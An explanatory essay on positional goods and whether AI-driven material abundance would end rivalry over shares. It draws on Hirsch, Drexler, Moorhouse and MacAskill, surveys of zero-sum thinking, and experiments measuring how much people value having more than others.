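# Positional goods and status rivalry under material abundance

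## What are positional goods, and why might abundance not supply them?

A positional good is one that economic growth cannot supply to everyone. Some goods are positional because their quantity hardly changes. Seafront plots are an example, because a coast has room for only so many, however rich people become. Other goods are positional because their value depends on comparison, such as first prize in a competition, which would mean little if every entrant won it. The economist Fred Hirsch coined the term in 1976 while trying to explain why growth still appealed to people in rich countries even though its results disappointed them. His idea also applies to a newer promise, that artificial intelligence (AI) will make goods so cheap that people will have no reason to quarrel over who gets what.

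Elon Musk, the chief executive of Tesla, came close to that promise in September 2026. He told a Chinese state broadcaster to expect "effectively universal high income" and doubted that money would matter at all, as Fore (2026) reports in *Elon Musk says money might 'not even matter' in the future*. "If you want a castle, robots will build you a castle," he said. Musk has a financial interest, since part of his pay at Tesla depends on delivering a million humanoid robots, and Fore notes that he has kept pushing back the date. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, is more guarded. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, written in July 2026, he asks which economic models would "help everyone thrive in a post-scarcity world", so he takes such a world seriously but leaves open how its wealth would be distributed. Neither man promises outright that conflict over shares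 would end, but that is the natural inference from a world without money. In *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, the economist Korinek (2024) describes an influential line of thought in Silicon Valley that supply and demand, prices and money might all become obsolete.

Growth may be much smaller than that, at least for some years. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the AI company Anthropic, models the American economy to 2030 under three sets of assumptions. Output ends up 1.6, 8.3 or 32 percent higher than it would have been without AI. In the extreme scenario, growth reaches 15 percent a year, which would double the economy in about five years. The paper attaches no probabilities to the scenarios and leaves out rapid advances in robotics, so Musk's builders are not in the model. According to Anthropic's *What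 will our economic future look like?*, a plain-language companion to the paper, some reviewers saw the extreme scenario as only a thought experiment, while more than one thought the model underestimated how much AI could speed up technological progress. None of the three scenarios amounts to material abundance, in which the goods and services that machines can produce are very cheap for nearly everyone. But if growth of 15 percent somehow continued past 2030, output would rise tenfold in less than 17 years.

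Whether abundance would end such conflicts also affects what AI developers should build. Alignment is the effort to make AI systems behave in line with human values and intentions. An alignment target is whatever a system's makers mean it to serve, which could be one user's wishes, everyone's combined preferences, or a set of principles. When people's wishes are compatible, the choice of target may make little practical difference, because a cheap cure can go to everyone who needs it. But two people who want the same plot of land, or who each want to finish ahead of the other, cannot both get their way, however capable the system is. Serving one of them means working against the other, so a system meant to serve both needs a rule for choosing between them or a reason to give one sort of wish less weight. Korinek argues that only humans can be the final judges of aligned behavior, but this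 does not settle whose judgment counts when humans want incompatible things.

### From Veblen to Hirsch

People suspected long before AI that wealth does not settle such rivalries. The American economist Thorstein Veblen published *The Theory of the Leisure Class* in 1899. As the philosopher Tyssedal (2025) recounts in *What is a positional good?*, Veblen held that people compare themselves invidiously with one another and award honor for wealth, leisure and what he called conspicuous consumption. The spending has to be visible for others to compare it. It buys status, a person's standing in the esteem of others, but a ranking has only one top place however much everybody spends.

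In his 1930 essay *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*, John Maynard Keynes distinguished absolute needs, which we feel whatever other people have, from relative needs, which we feel only because satisfying them lifts us above others. He granted that relative needs may be insatiable but was still optimistic, because he expected living standards in the leading countries to rise four to eight times within a century. That would be enough to meet absolute needs, and people would then work perhaps fifteen hours a week and turn to other things. The fifteen-hour week has not arrived, and competition over relative needs is one of several possible explanations.

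The British economist Roy Harrod moved the argument from feelings to supply. In a short 1958 essay on whether growth could bring general satiety, he separated "democratic wealth", which everyone can have, from "oligarchic wealth", satisfactions that "could never in any circumstances whatever be made available to the majority". His examples of oligarchic wealth were a home in the choicest part of New York, fine old masterpieces, and mansions and private parks that need a large staff. Mansions were out of the majority's reach in large part because no society has enough people for everyone to employ servants, and robots could change that. So Musk's castle is not an absurd case, because much of what made castles oligarchic might become cheap. The best sites would still be scarce, since only a few castles can fit on any one headland.

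In *Social Limits to Growth*, Hirsch built on Harrod and divided the economy into a material part, where output per worker can keep rising, and a positional part, where it cannot. As growth met people's basic needs, he argued, they came to want the suburban houses, leisure land and superior jobs that the rich had enjoyed but that not everyone could have. In the chapter *The Neglected Realm of Social Scarcity* (Hirsch, 1976), he held that no amount of growth could satisfy desires for social distinction, exclusive access and leadership positions. The boundary between the two parts depends partly on taste. A service belongs to the material part if machines can take it over without loss of quality "as it appears to the consumer", so a concert by robots belongs there only if audiences accept it as a concert.

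### Kinds of scarcity and what follows from them

Every good with a price is scarce in the everyday economic sense that people want more of it than there is. Hirsch looked for a narrower kind of scarcity and found more than one source of it.

The clearest case is physical scarcity, where nature or history has set the quantity, as with natural landscapes and Old Master paintings. Korinek applies the same idea to an economy run by AI. An advanced AI chip cost about $60,000 when he wrote, but factories will make more and the price of that computing power will fall. Factories can't make more land or another original *Mona Lisa*, and people care about having the original even when a copy is almost perfect.

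Hirsch's other limits are social. In what he called direct social scarcity, wider supply itself destroys the satisfaction, because a status symbol no longer confers status once everyone owns it. Hirsch traced the desire for such things to envy, emulation and pride. In incidental social scarcity, people want the good for its own qualities, but other users get in the way. Roads become congested, and an "undiscovered" tourist destination loses that appeal once enough visitors have found it, although the beach is as beautiful as before. Hirsch also included leadership here because he thought people enjoy command less when they share it. The categories overlap in practice. A painting makes a good status symbol because nobody can produce another, and a change of fashion can suddenly make a neglected object scarce.

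Hirsch never gave a succinct definition of positional goods, so Tyssedal reconstructs one from his usage. They are scarce goods whose supply is fixed or nearly fixed, at least without a loss of quality and at least in the short or medium term. The qualifications are needed because a suburb can take a few more houses before it stops feeling like a suburb, and a city can eventually build another road. Seawater does not count because it is finite but not scarce, and neither does a good with ready substitutes. "Fixed-supply good" is a handier name for this class. Hirsch's own word, "positional", presumably refers to how people get hold of such a good. If many people apply for three attractive jobs, the three with the best qualifications get them, and if two houses are for sale in a sought-after street, they go to the two highest bidders. Access depends on one's position in the distribution of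 something else, usually money or education.

Three things can happen when more people want a fixed-supply good than can have it. If nothing limits access, the good becomes crowded. Families move to a suburb to be near open country, then another ring of suburbs cuts them off from it, and they all end up somewhere less pleasant than the place they chose. If property rights or zoning rules limit access, the market becomes an auction with many more bidders than lots, which is how Hirsch described the market for leisure land. Where employers rather than sellers choose who gets the good, as with leadership jobs, they screen harder as more people compete, and candidates study for years to reach posts that their predecessors reached with less schooling.

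### Three definitions under one name

Later writers kept Hirsch's term but changed its meaning. The economist Robert H. Frank, whose usage now dominates economics, applies it to goods whose value depends relatively heavily on how they compare with others of their kind. His standard examples are suits and houses. These are comparative goods, and the comparison need not involve status. Tyssedal points out that a pair of headphones may give less pleasure once its owner has tried a better pair, even if nobody else ever sees them. Philosophers mostly follow Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift, who in 2006 defined positional goods as those whose absolute value to a possessor depends on the possessor's place in the distribution of the good. Their main examples are education, legal representation and political influence. Most of these are contest goods, whose usefulness depends on how much one has relative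 to one's rivals.

The definitions sort even simple cases differently:

| Good | Hirsch: fixed or near-fixed supply | Frank: value depends heavily on comparison | Brighouse and Swift: value depends on place in the distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the seashore | Yes | No | No |
| Headphones | No | Yes | No |
| Health | No | No | Yes, where it helps in competing for jobs |
| High social status | Yes | Yes | Yes |

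The last row shows why the confusion persists. Any ranking has a fixed number of top places, so the best comparative goods are also fixed-supply goods, and people who have status in mind can use any of the definitions without noticing a difference. But a finding about goods that are positional under one definition may not apply to goods that are positional under another. Health is positional for Brighouse and Swift because healthy people have an edge in the job market, yet people's spending on health follows the pattern of goods that are not positional in Frank's sense.

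Tyssedal also uses Hirsch's definition against Brighouse and Swift's claim that taking some of a positional good from those with most makes those with less better off in some respect. Suppose ten people compete for three attractive jobs, and employers pick the three with the most education. If the gaps in education narrow but the order stays the same, the same three people get the jobs. If everyone's education becomes exactly equal, employers must find another way to fill the three jobs, and nobody can say in advance that it will favor those who lost under the old one. The jobs are what is scarce, and education only determines who gets them. The argument is convincing where rank alone settles the outcome, but less so for a lawsuit, where a smaller gap between the two sides' lawyers plausibly does improve the weaker side's chances. Tyssedal allows that a favorable verdict is harder to describe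 as a scarce good.

On Hirsch's account, rivalry can persist under material abundance even among people who care nothing for status. They will still compete for a good they all like for its own sake if there is too little of it to go round. The tradition of Veblen instead traces rivalry to the wish to outdo others. If that were the only source, rivalry would decline as people cared less about status and disappear if they stopped caring.

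### Ten households and one plot

Suppose ten households bid for a single seafront plot. Their yearly incomes run from $40,000 to $130,000 in steps of $10,000, and each will pay up to two years' income. They all want the plot because they like to swim before breakfast, not because they want to impress the neighbors. The bidding stops just above $240,000, when the second-richest household drops out, and the richest gets the plot.

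If every income rises tenfold, the second-richest household drops out at $2.4 million instead, and the same winner pays just over that, again a little under two years' income. In symbols, if each household bids up to *b* times its income and the second-highest income is *y*, the price is about *by*. Multiplying all incomes by *k* changes the price to *kby* and leaves the order of the bidders unchanged. The other nine households are far better off in everything that machines can make, but they are no closer to getting the plot.

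Growth might instead show up as falling prices. If incomes stay the same and machine-made goods fall to a tenth of their former price, the plot still sells for about $240,000, but it now costs ten times as much in terms of those goods. Korinek makes this point against the forecast that AI will make *everything* cheap. Who gets what depends on relative prices, and when one good becomes cheaper in terms of another, the other must become more expensive in terms of the first.

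The tenfold figure depends on bids rising in proportion to income. Bids might rise more slowly if rich people found other things to enjoy. They would rise faster if, for example, each household first set aside $30,000 a year for living costs that did not rise, and bid a fixed multiple of the remainder. The runner-up's spare income would then go from $90,000 to $1.17 million, and the price would go up thirteenfold. How land prices actually behave is an empirical question.

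Incomes would also not all rise at the same rate. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, pay in cognitive occupations in 2030 is 11.5 percent lower than it would have been without AI, and pay in all other occupations is 34 percent higher. An electrician's family could then outbid an accountant's for a plot of land, in a country that had become a third richer. Owners of capital gain most. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie*, is reassured that total labor income in this scenario ends almost where it would have been without AI, since workers get 45 percent of an economy 1.32 times as large, compared with 60 percent before. A family living on wages could therefore buy as much food and furniture as before, but income from capital would be about 80 percent higher, so a family living on dividends could more easily outbid them for land.

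Hirsch called competition of this kind a zero-sum game, in which every gain is someone else's loss. Tyssedal corrects him, noting that this is true only where supply is strictly fixed. If there is only one plot, a household can get it only by keeping the others out. But if the town can open a second plot without spoiling the beach, the runner-up gains and the winner need not lose anything. Many of Hirsch's own examples are goods whose supply is nearly fixed, so "zero-sum" is a fair approximation for them but not strictly accurate.

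Often the result is worse than zero-sum. The auction itself destroys nothing, since the winner's money goes to the seller. The waste comes from positional competition, which means using effort or money to move ahead of others in the queue for a positional good. Suppose that all ten households give up their evenings to earn 10 percent more. The price rises to about $264,000, and the richest household wins again. The households have lost their evenings, but the loss is partial because they can spend their extra earnings on other things. The loss is more complete in the case of the three jobs. If all ten candidates study for another year and keep their order, the same three get the jobs, and the ten extra years of study are wasted except insofar as they make the candidates better at the work. Each decision was sensible for the person who made it, because anyone who stayed out would have fallen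 behind. Hirsch borrowed the phrase "tyranny of small decisions" for this pattern, and he thought that people could avoid much of the waste by coordinating.

He did not expect them to manage it easily. He argued that people could worry less about their shares while growth was making everyone better off, but that intense conflict over distribution would return once they wanted goods that growth cannot multiply. By contrast, the engineer Eric Drexler argues that the very large gains AI could bring strengthen the case for cooperation.

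## Could a much larger economy make people stop fighting over shares?

Drexler argued in a 2018 talk in London, and again in a 2024 essay, *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, that economic growth would remove much of the reason to quarrel over shares if it were large and fast enough. "Paretotopian" combines "utopia" with "Pareto improvement", the economist's term for a change that leaves someone better off and no one worse off in their own judgment. His claim is more modest than Musk's. He accepts that resources stay finite and that dividing them is still a zero-sum game, but argues that people would have less to gain by winning it.

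He starts with two parties, A and B, which could be people, companies or countries. They divide a fixed stock of resources, so anything A gains B loses. He measures their gains by utility, a number for how well off someone is, and assumes that utility rises with the logarithm of resources. Each doubling then adds the same utility, so going from $100,000 to $200,000 is worth as much as going from $100 million to $200 million. The poorer party may therefore lose more utility from a transfer than the richer one gains, but this alone doesn't remove the conflict, because the two still want opposite things.

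Next he lets the total grow. If it grows by 50 percent, both parties can gain, but if one takes 90 percent of the larger total, the other is left with 0.15 units, down from 0.5. A therefore has a strong reason to try this, and B has a strong reason to resist. If the total grows a thousandfold, the party left with 10 percent has 100 units. Once the total has grown more than fivefold, even a party with only 10 percent is richer than at the start.

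The last step in Drexler's argument is the risk of conflict. A party that tries to take nearly everything provokes resistance and may lose what it could have had by sharing. His extreme case is global destruction. So even a selfish party should aim for a division the others find reasonably fair. He thinks it also helps that some desires are satiable, so more resources soon add little satisfaction, and that many people can use the same information without depriving one another. But leaders have to see the abundance coming before they choose their policies. He told his audience that states expecting abundance would find it absurd to fight over resources in the South China Sea.

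Timing is a difficulty for Drexler's argument, which depends on the whole expansion happening within the period that decision-makers plan for. Drexler puts the usual growth of world output at around 3.5 percent a year, and at that rate a thousandfold increase takes two centuries. At 15 percent, the rate in the extreme scenario that Korinek and colleagues modeled for 2030, it would still take about 50 years.

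### The odds at which a grab pays

Drexler's diagrams have no probabilities in them, but it is easy to supply some. Suppose A and B start equal and the total will grow a thousandfold if they cooperate. An equal split multiplies each party's holding by 1,000, a gain of ln 1,000 = 6.91. If A successfully grabs 90 percent, its holding grows 1,800 times, a gain of ln 1,800 = 7.50. If the grab fails, say that both parties end up back where they started and gain nothing. With *p* as the chance of failure, grabbing pays only when

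(1 − *p*) × 7.50 > 6.91,

which means that *p* must be below about 8 percent. If the total grew by only 50 percent, a grab would pay even with a 59 percent chance of failure. So on these assumptions Drexler is right, and by a wide margin.

If A also cares about being ahead, the simplest way to model this is to add a status term, ln(own/other), with the same weight as A's own holding. The term is zero for an equal split and ln 9 = 2.20 for a 90–10 split, which raises the threshold from about 8 percent to about 29 percent. The size of the economy cancels out of the ratio, so growth gives A more to lose but leaves the status gain from a 90–10 split at 2.20, even if the total grows a thousandfold.

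The table shows the highest chance of failure at which trying to take 90 percent is still worthwhile. In the last two rows, A's wants are satisfied quickly. A holding *x* times the original is worth 1 − 1/*x* instead of ln *x*, so the first small gain counts for as much as it would under ln *x*, but the total gain can never exceed 1.

| What A cares about | Total grows 1.5 times | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times |
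|---|---|---|---|
| Own holding (logarithmic) | 59% | 8% | 4% |
| Own holding (logarithmic) and status | 87% | 29% | 17% |
| Own holding (fills up quickly) | 47% | 0.04% | Almost 0% |
| Own holding (fills up quickly) and status | 88% | 69% | 69% |

Satiation is one of Drexler's reasons for optimism, and the third row supports this. If A has satiable wants and no interest in status, it should not risk a grab with even a 1 in 2,000 chance of failure. But if A also wants to be ahead, satiation makes matters much worse. Once A has nearly everything it wants for its own sake, status is almost the only thing left to gain, and no amount of further growth brings the threshold below 69 percent. The weight on status here is arbitrary, and the result depends heavily on how much people care about status.

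The 8 percent figure also depends on what happens after a failed grab. Under logarithmic utility, moving from half of the total to 90 percent is worth ln 1.8 = 0.59 at every scale. A thousandfold expansion is worth 6.91, but this deters a grab only if failure puts the expansion at risk. Suppose instead that a failed grab destroys half of the enlarged total and the parties split the rest equally. A grab is then worth attempting if the chance of failure is below 46 percent, whether the economy has grown tenfold or a millionfold. Abundance should therefore restrain two nuclear powers more than two heirs in a lawsuit, who can fight without endangering the economy.

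Drexler knows that the logarithm isn't enough for his argument. In a footnote, he says he thinks most people who receive $100,000 a year would be far more eager to double that sum than to get $200 million rather than $100 million, although the two differences are equal on a logarithmic scale. He infers that the value of an outcome depends on where people stand when they choose, and that decision-makers would in effect face one large choice instead of a series of small ones. This is plausible for someone who still has $100,000, but less so for the same person ten years later, who has grown used to $100 million and has a neighbor with twice as much. A settlement that everyone welcomed beforehand would have to hold among people who no longer compare it with their old lives.

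He has his own reservations about status and power. He grants that caring about relative status can limit how far interests align, though he thinks abundance would help "to some degree", because everyone could have a high standard of living even with great inequality. In the talk he imagined a future in which the billionaires stay on top and build starships while the global poor "only have orbital spacecraft". The ranking would be unchanged, which would probably satisfy the people at the top more than those at the bottom. If B cares about status as much as A does in the example above, the economy must grow 45-fold, rather than fivefold, before a 10 percent share leaves B better off than at the start.

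Drexler worries more about power. He says people object to others' wealth largely because the wealthy tend to use it at other people's expense. Part of his answer is security systems that can defend but not attack, so that one party's resources need not threaten another's safety. He thinks such systems are technically possible but leaves the details for later work. They would have to deal with arms races, in which each side's protection looks like a threat to the other.

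### Wishes that never fill up

In *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay for the research organization Forethought, Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill look further ahead, to a time when the people in charge are millions or billions of times richer than today's. They examine a hopeful argument that, as people get richer, their selfish wants are satisfied fairly quickly, while their wish to do good is satisfied slowly if at all, since there is always someone else to help. If so, a very rich person with even a weak wish to do good should end up spending nearly all their money on it.

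They agree that if people deliberately decide how to use the resources of the cosmos, most will go to the wishes whose returns diminish most slowly, but they argue that these need not be kind wishes. Someone might want 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000 years, or want ever more shrines to their own image. Another might want more "galactic-scale art installations" than a rival has. In a shorter summary, Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, MacAskill compares the wish to own galaxies to stamp collecting.

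The behavior of today's billionaires weakly supports these doubts. They already have nearly every personal comfort that money can buy. Moorhouse and MacAskill put their total wealth at around $16 trillion, which would yield $800 billion a year at a 5 percent return. Billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, or roughly 6 percent of that yield. Some may plan to give much more at the end of their lives, which an annual figure would miss.

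Economists call a wish linear if twice the resources satisfy it twice as well. If A's wish for resources were linear, A would gain from trying to grab 90 percent whenever the chance of failure was below about 44 percent, and further growth would barely lower that threshold. Drexler's argument therefore fails for such a person, even one who cares nothing about status. In a very rich world, everyone else has stopped wanting more, so people with linear wishes matter most.

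### Rivals who want different things

People fight over shares only when they want the same things, and often they don't. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine a multimillionaire who longs to own every Roman coin that bears Julius Caesar's portrait. The supply of these coins is fixed, and some museums and sentimental owners refuse to sell. But nobody has to lose for him to get most of the coins, because the other owners would rather have his money, and buying them takes only a tiny fraction of the world's wealth.

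They think groups with different moral views could make much larger bargains of this kind. Suppose most people want a pleasant, recognizably human civilization, and a minority of utilitarians wants as much happiness as possible wherever it can exist. The majority could have the Milky Way and the utilitarians all the other galaxies within reach. Each group would get nearly everything it wants. Sometimes the same resources can serve two ideals at once. People who care only about bliss and people who care mainly about wisdom might agree to create a society of beings who have both. Advanced AI would make such deals easier to find and could make contracts impossible to break, so a lack of trust would no longer prevent bargains.

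The gains from trade shrink when people want similar things. Two believers who both value worship, but of different gods, have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist. Moorhouse and MacAskill also expect little trade between groups that value each extra unit of resources as much as the last, unless some use of resources serves both. Two people who each want to outrank the other are in a similar position. Today one might accept money to step aside, but material abundance makes this harder because the buyer can offer only things the seller already has in plenty.

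The timing of a bargain may matter. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that people whose wants are partly satiable might settle for modest shares now, because those shares would cover their strongest wants. Once the same people are very rich, only their insatiable wants remain unmet, and satisfying everyone becomes much harder. This fits Drexler's hope that rivals will agree before the abundance arrives. Delay could also rule out agreements that are possible today.

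Differences in values also make threats possible. In another of the paper's examples, Bob cares deeply about animals and Alice does not. Alice can threaten to mistreat large numbers of them unless Bob hands over some of his resources. She loses little by doing this, and Bob loses whether he complies or refuses. People with good values may be less willing to threaten others, so extortion could take resources from them in particular. Carrying out even a few threats could do great damage if, as many moral views hold, bad things matter more than good ones.

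A legal system might forbid such threats, but Moorhouse and MacAskill are not sure that all parties would accept it or that it would last. They say they haven't studied the problem closely and note that little has been published on it, partly because writing about threats may encourage them. More wealth would not obviously protect Bob, because it gives him more to hand over and makes it easier for Alice to hurt what he cares about.

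### Growth and zero-sum beliefs

No society has gone through a thousandfold expansion, so nobody can test Drexler's argument directly. But economists have studied whether people who experienced more growth are less inclined to think that one person's gain is another's loss. For *Zero-Sum Thinking and the Roots of US Political Differences*, Chinoy, Nunn and colleagues (2026) surveyed about 20,400 US residents between October 2020 and July 2023. Respondents rated their agreement with four statements that when one side gets richer, another loses. The statements covered ethnic groups, citizens and noncitizens, trading partners, and income classes. People who agreed with one statement tended to agree with the others, so the economists combined the answers into an index from 0 to 1. The average is about 0.51, and the standard deviation, a measure of spread, is 0.21.

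People who score higher on the index favor more redistribution, more affirmative action and tighter limits on immigration. On a scale from 0 to 1, support for redistribution is about 0.13 higher at the top of the index than at the bottom among households with incomes under $25,000, and about 0.20 higher among those above $100,000. Self-interest can't be the whole explanation, since the richer group would pay for the redistribution. Part of the link comes from overlap between the questions, and the figures fall to 0.04 and 0.12 when the economists leave the statement about income classes out of the index.

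Chinoy and colleagues also asked how respondents' household incomes compared with those of other families, on five levels from far below average to far above. They asked the same about the homes in which respondents, their parents and their grandparents grew up. For each level respondents had risen above their parents, they scored on average 0.022 lower on the zero-sum index, about a tenth of a standard deviation. Rises in earlier generations are associated with similarly lower scores, while falls make little difference. These levels measure rank, and families can't all climb from below average to above it. If climbing is what makes people less zero-sum, growth can't make everyone less zero-sum in this way.

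Growth itself seems to have a much smaller effect. Older Americans, many of whom grew up while the incomes of the poorer half were rising fast, think in less zero-sum terms than younger ones. But a survey of a single country cannot separate the effect of growing up in good times from the effect of being old. Chinoy and colleagues therefore used the World Values Survey, which asked people in 72 countries to place themselves on a ten-point scale from believing that people can only get rich at others' expense to believing that wealth can grow until there is enough for everyone.

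Among 91,029 respondents, those whose countries grew faster during their first 20 years gave less zero-sum answers. With answers converted to a scale from 0 to 1, the slope is −0.372, with a standard error of 0.099, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the effect is small. Five percentage points more growth in every one of those years would make a country about two and a half times as rich by the end of the period as it would otherwise have been, yet it goes with an average answer only about 0.02 lower, or about a sixth of a point on the original ten-point scale. The single question is also a rough measure, since its correlation with the four-part index was only 0.18 among the Americans who answered both.

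An experiment in Kananga, a city in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, comes closer to showing how people treat rivals than evidence about their beliefs on wealth does. *How scarcity politics eats liberalism*, an article in the online magazine The Argument, explains that researchers gave out money in one of two ways. Some players saw it go to those who ranked highest on a test, while others saw it depend on draws from a basket, where one player's lucky draw didn't reduce what anyone else got. Each player could then pay to raise or lower another player's winnings. Those who had seen the money go by rank were more likely to spend some of their own just to reduce what the winner got.

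The same research team found that people whose villages had more rain when they were young, and so presumably better harvests, saw the world as less zero-sum. Material conditions therefore seem to matter, but so do the rules for who gets what. Machines could make food and furniture plentiful while people still got seafront plots and leadership jobs according to their rank.

### Hirsch's forecast

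Hirsch wanted to explain what he called the "distributional compulsion". In Tyssedal's account, this is the tension between a strong concern with who gets what and the rival idea of making everyone better off by producing more. Emerich (1977), in *Progress on Tiptoe*, a review of Hirsch's book in the Harvard student newspaper, called it a paradox that modern societies were increasingly occupied with dividing the pie. Hirsch attributed this to people's desires shifting toward positional goods. He feared that "Hobbesian strife", which recalls Thomas Hobbes's war of all against all, would displace "Smithian harmony", which recalls Adam Smith's idea that people who pursue their own interests in a market also serve one another.

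Economic theory does not settle whether he was right. In the model of *Social Macroeconomics* (2019), growth pushes people toward rivalry. Friendship and mutual support take time that technology can do little to reduce, so as people become more productive they turn to individual consumption and status-seeking instead. A discussion paper from Statistics Norway, *Are there social limits to growth?*, concludes that there is no reason in principle to expect more status-seeking in richer societies. Having plenty of ordinary goods may turn people toward status, but prices also change, and this can more than cancel the effect. The seafront plot suggests how, since getting ahead of the others costs more when everyone can bid more, and some people may decide that it isn't worth it.

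The United States is far richer than when Hirsch wrote, yet young Americans see the world in more zero-sum terms than older ones. Chinoy and colleagues attribute this difference to slow growth in the incomes of the poorer half while younger people were growing up. If they are right, the age gap fits Hirsch's forecast less well than it appears to, because it came from too little growth and he expected trouble even where growth was healthy.

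The international results can't show which of these explanations is right, because they compare people of different ages within the same country and the same survey. That comparison can show whether faster growth in youth goes with less zero-sum beliefs, but not whether people in rich countries are more zero-sum than people in poor ones. Hirsch's forecast was about how rich a society has become. The results are evidence against a cruder version of his idea, in which growth itself makes people more suspicious of one another's gains.

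Housing may be a better test, because a rich society has kept it scarce. The Argument blames Massachusetts's high prices on a housing supply that has grown more slowly than the population. In a poll there, 47.2 percent agreed that migrants were taking up affordable housing that should go to Americans first. Hirsch predicted this kind of quarrel, and it is happening in a wealthy, liberal state. But the scarcity comes at least partly from land-use rules that voters could change, so it is weaker evidence about goods that nobody can make more of. A 2016 blog post, *Fred Hirsch's Social Limits to Growth*, objects that Hirsch never shows why people shouldn't simply learn to live with such limits. That objection is fair for vacation homes in the Hamptons, but less convincing when a family can't find anywhere to live.

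Zero-sum habits may also outlast the conditions that produced them. In the American survey, people who report an enslaved ancestor score about 0.08 higher on the zero-sum index than otherwise similar people. The category covers internment and indentured servitude as well as chattel slavery, which ended in the United States more than 150 years ago. Drexler concedes that the effects of competition for resources would persist even if the competition vanished. According to *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests* (2026), people who act as if every interaction were zero-sum sometimes do better than others even where everyone could gain, so there is no general reason to expect the habit to die out, even with experience.

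If growth during childhood makes people more trusting of others' gains, the speed of growth matters as well as its total. The generation that lived through a thousandfold expansion would have seen nearly everyone gain at once. Their grandchildren might be just as rich but grow up in an economy that had stopped growing, where most of the changes they noticed would be in who had more than whom.

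## How strongly do people want to have more than others?

How much abundance would discourage a grab depends on how much people care about being ahead, which was only a guess in the example of A and B. Researchers have tried to measure this desire by asking people to choose between imaginary worlds, or by looking at what people pay for things their neighbors can't have.

### Choosing between two worlds

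The economists Sara Solnick and David Hemenway published the best-known survey on this question in 1998. They asked 257 students, faculty and staff at the Harvard School of Public Health which of two worlds they would rather live in, with the same prices in both. In one world, you earn $50,000 a year and other people earn $25,000. In the other, you earn $100,000 and other people earn $200,000. About half chose the first world, giving up half the income they could have had in order to have more than others.

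The answers depended heavily on the good. According to *Mea Culpa*, a blog post that collects findings from such surveys, people in the 1998 study were most willing to accept less attractiveness or intelligence if they would still have more than others, and least willing to accept less vacation time on the same terms. They also chose to be ahead more often for their children than for themselves. In a later study by Solnick and Hemenway, *Are Positional Concerns Stronger in Some Domains than in Others?* (2005), health and safety ranked near the bottom for positional concern. Few people, it seems, would accept a more dangerous life to be safer than their neighbors. *Keeping up with the Joneses* (2021), a survey about health-related goods, found that most participants had egalitarian preferences.

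The desire to have more than others differs in degree from one good to another. In *How Much do We Care About Absolute Versus Relative Income and Consumption?* (2005), Alpizar, Carlsson and Johansson-Stenman found that people cared about their relative position even in vacations and insurance, and about the absolute amount even in cars and housing. People therefore value a house both for how it compares with other houses and for the space it provides.

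In December 2022, Behringer, Endres and van Treeck (2024), in *Revisiting Positional Choice*, offered 1,552 adults in Germany a milder version of the income question. They could have €3,000 a month while others had €2,000, or €4,000 while others had €6,000. Respondents could also say they had no preference. Having more than others now meant giving up a quarter of the larger income rather than half, yet only 32.8 percent chose it. For leisure time, 25.3 percent chose to have more than others, and 16.4 percent chose a larger debt so that they would owe less than others. A child's IQ was the only item for which more people chose the relative advantage than the absolute one.

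These answers allow a rough check on the weight that the example of A and B gave to status. Suppose that a person's satisfaction is

ln(own income) + *w* × ln(own income/others' income),

where *w* is the weight on being ahead. The example used *w* = 1. Someone who prefers $50,000 in the Harvard question must have a *w* above 0.5, and someone who prefers €3,000 in the German one must have a *w* above about 0.35. So roughly half of the Harvard respondents were above 0.5, but only a third of the Germans were clearly above even 0.35. If A's weight is 0.5, the highest chance of failure at which a grab pays in a thousandfold expansion drops from 29 to 20 percent. If A's other wants fill up quickly, it drops from 69 to 52 percent. A more realistic weight therefore helps Drexler's case, but a satiated A would still gamble at even odds.

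It is hard to say how much of the gap between Harvard and Germany is cultural, because the samples and the sums differed. Where researchers have used similar methods, countries often look alike. Carlsson and Qin report that an earlier survey found very small differences between Chinese and American students. A French replication of Solnick and Hemenway's work mostly matched the original, and a random sample of Swedes cared a lot about relative income and cars but not about relative leisure or car safety. In Vietnam, two-thirds of respondents cared about relative income, and a fifth would keep giving up income to stay ahead. *Conspicuous Consumption in the United States and China* uses spending data rather than hypothetical choices, and estimates that Chinese consumers care 20 percent more than Americans about what their peers believe about their well-being. That figure depends on the paper's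 model of why people buy things, but it doesn't suggest that the motive is limited to one culture.

People may want to be only slightly ahead of others. The University of Vermont summed up a later American survey by Solnick as "just ahead of the Joneses". Wanting a small lead sounds more modest than wanting first place, but two neighbors still can't both be ahead of each other.

The choices in all these surveys are imaginary and have no consequences, so someone may pick the €3,000 because it seems the cleverer answer, or avoid it because it looks envious. Behringer and colleagues tried to check this by asking respondents how often they compared themselves with other people. Those who did so more often were more likely to choose the relative advantage for every item except debt, as one would expect if the answers reflect a real concern with standing. But the same people supplied both sets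 of answers, and other motives also influenced their choices. Respondents who believed strongly in hard work tended to pick the world where they had less leisure but others had even less, perhaps because they wanted to work more and not because they wanted more leisure than others.

### Paying to have what others can't

Experiments with real money avoid some of these problems. The economists Imas and Madarász (2023), in *Superiority-Seeking and the Preference for Exclusion*, propose that people value a thing more when somebody else wants it even more than they do and can't get it. Suppose a print is worth *v* to you for its own sake and a larger amount *u* to someone who has no chance to buy it. You would then pay

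*v* + *α*(*u* − *v*),

where *α* measures how much you enjoy the other person's unmet wish. If the print is worth $4 to you and $10 to the other person, and *α* is 0.5, you would pay $7. If the other person can buy one too, or wants it less than you do, you would pay only $4.

The first test involved 118 people in a laboratory, in groups of four, six or eight. Everyone had earned $15 from another task and could spend it on a custom T-shirt. Participants wrote down the most they would pay, and the experimenter then drew a price at random. Anyone whose figure was above that price bought a shirt for it, so nobody could gain by writing down a false figure. In some sessions, the experimenter first rolled a die in front of the group to decide who would lose the chance to buy. Those who kept their chance did not have to compete for a shirt, and they could infer nothing about its quality from the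 die roll. Yet the median amount they would pay was $5, compared with $2.50 in sessions where nobody was excluded.

An auction with 274 people separated this effect from ordinary competition. Barring some people from bidding made the others bid more, although having fewer rivals for the only shirt on sale should have lowered their bids. Barring two people out of six at random raised bids about twice as much as enlarging a group from four bidders to six. The effect was much smaller when the experimenter barred the people who had said they wanted the shirt least. This supports the idea that people value a thing more when keener people are denied it. However, the average bid was only $1.41.

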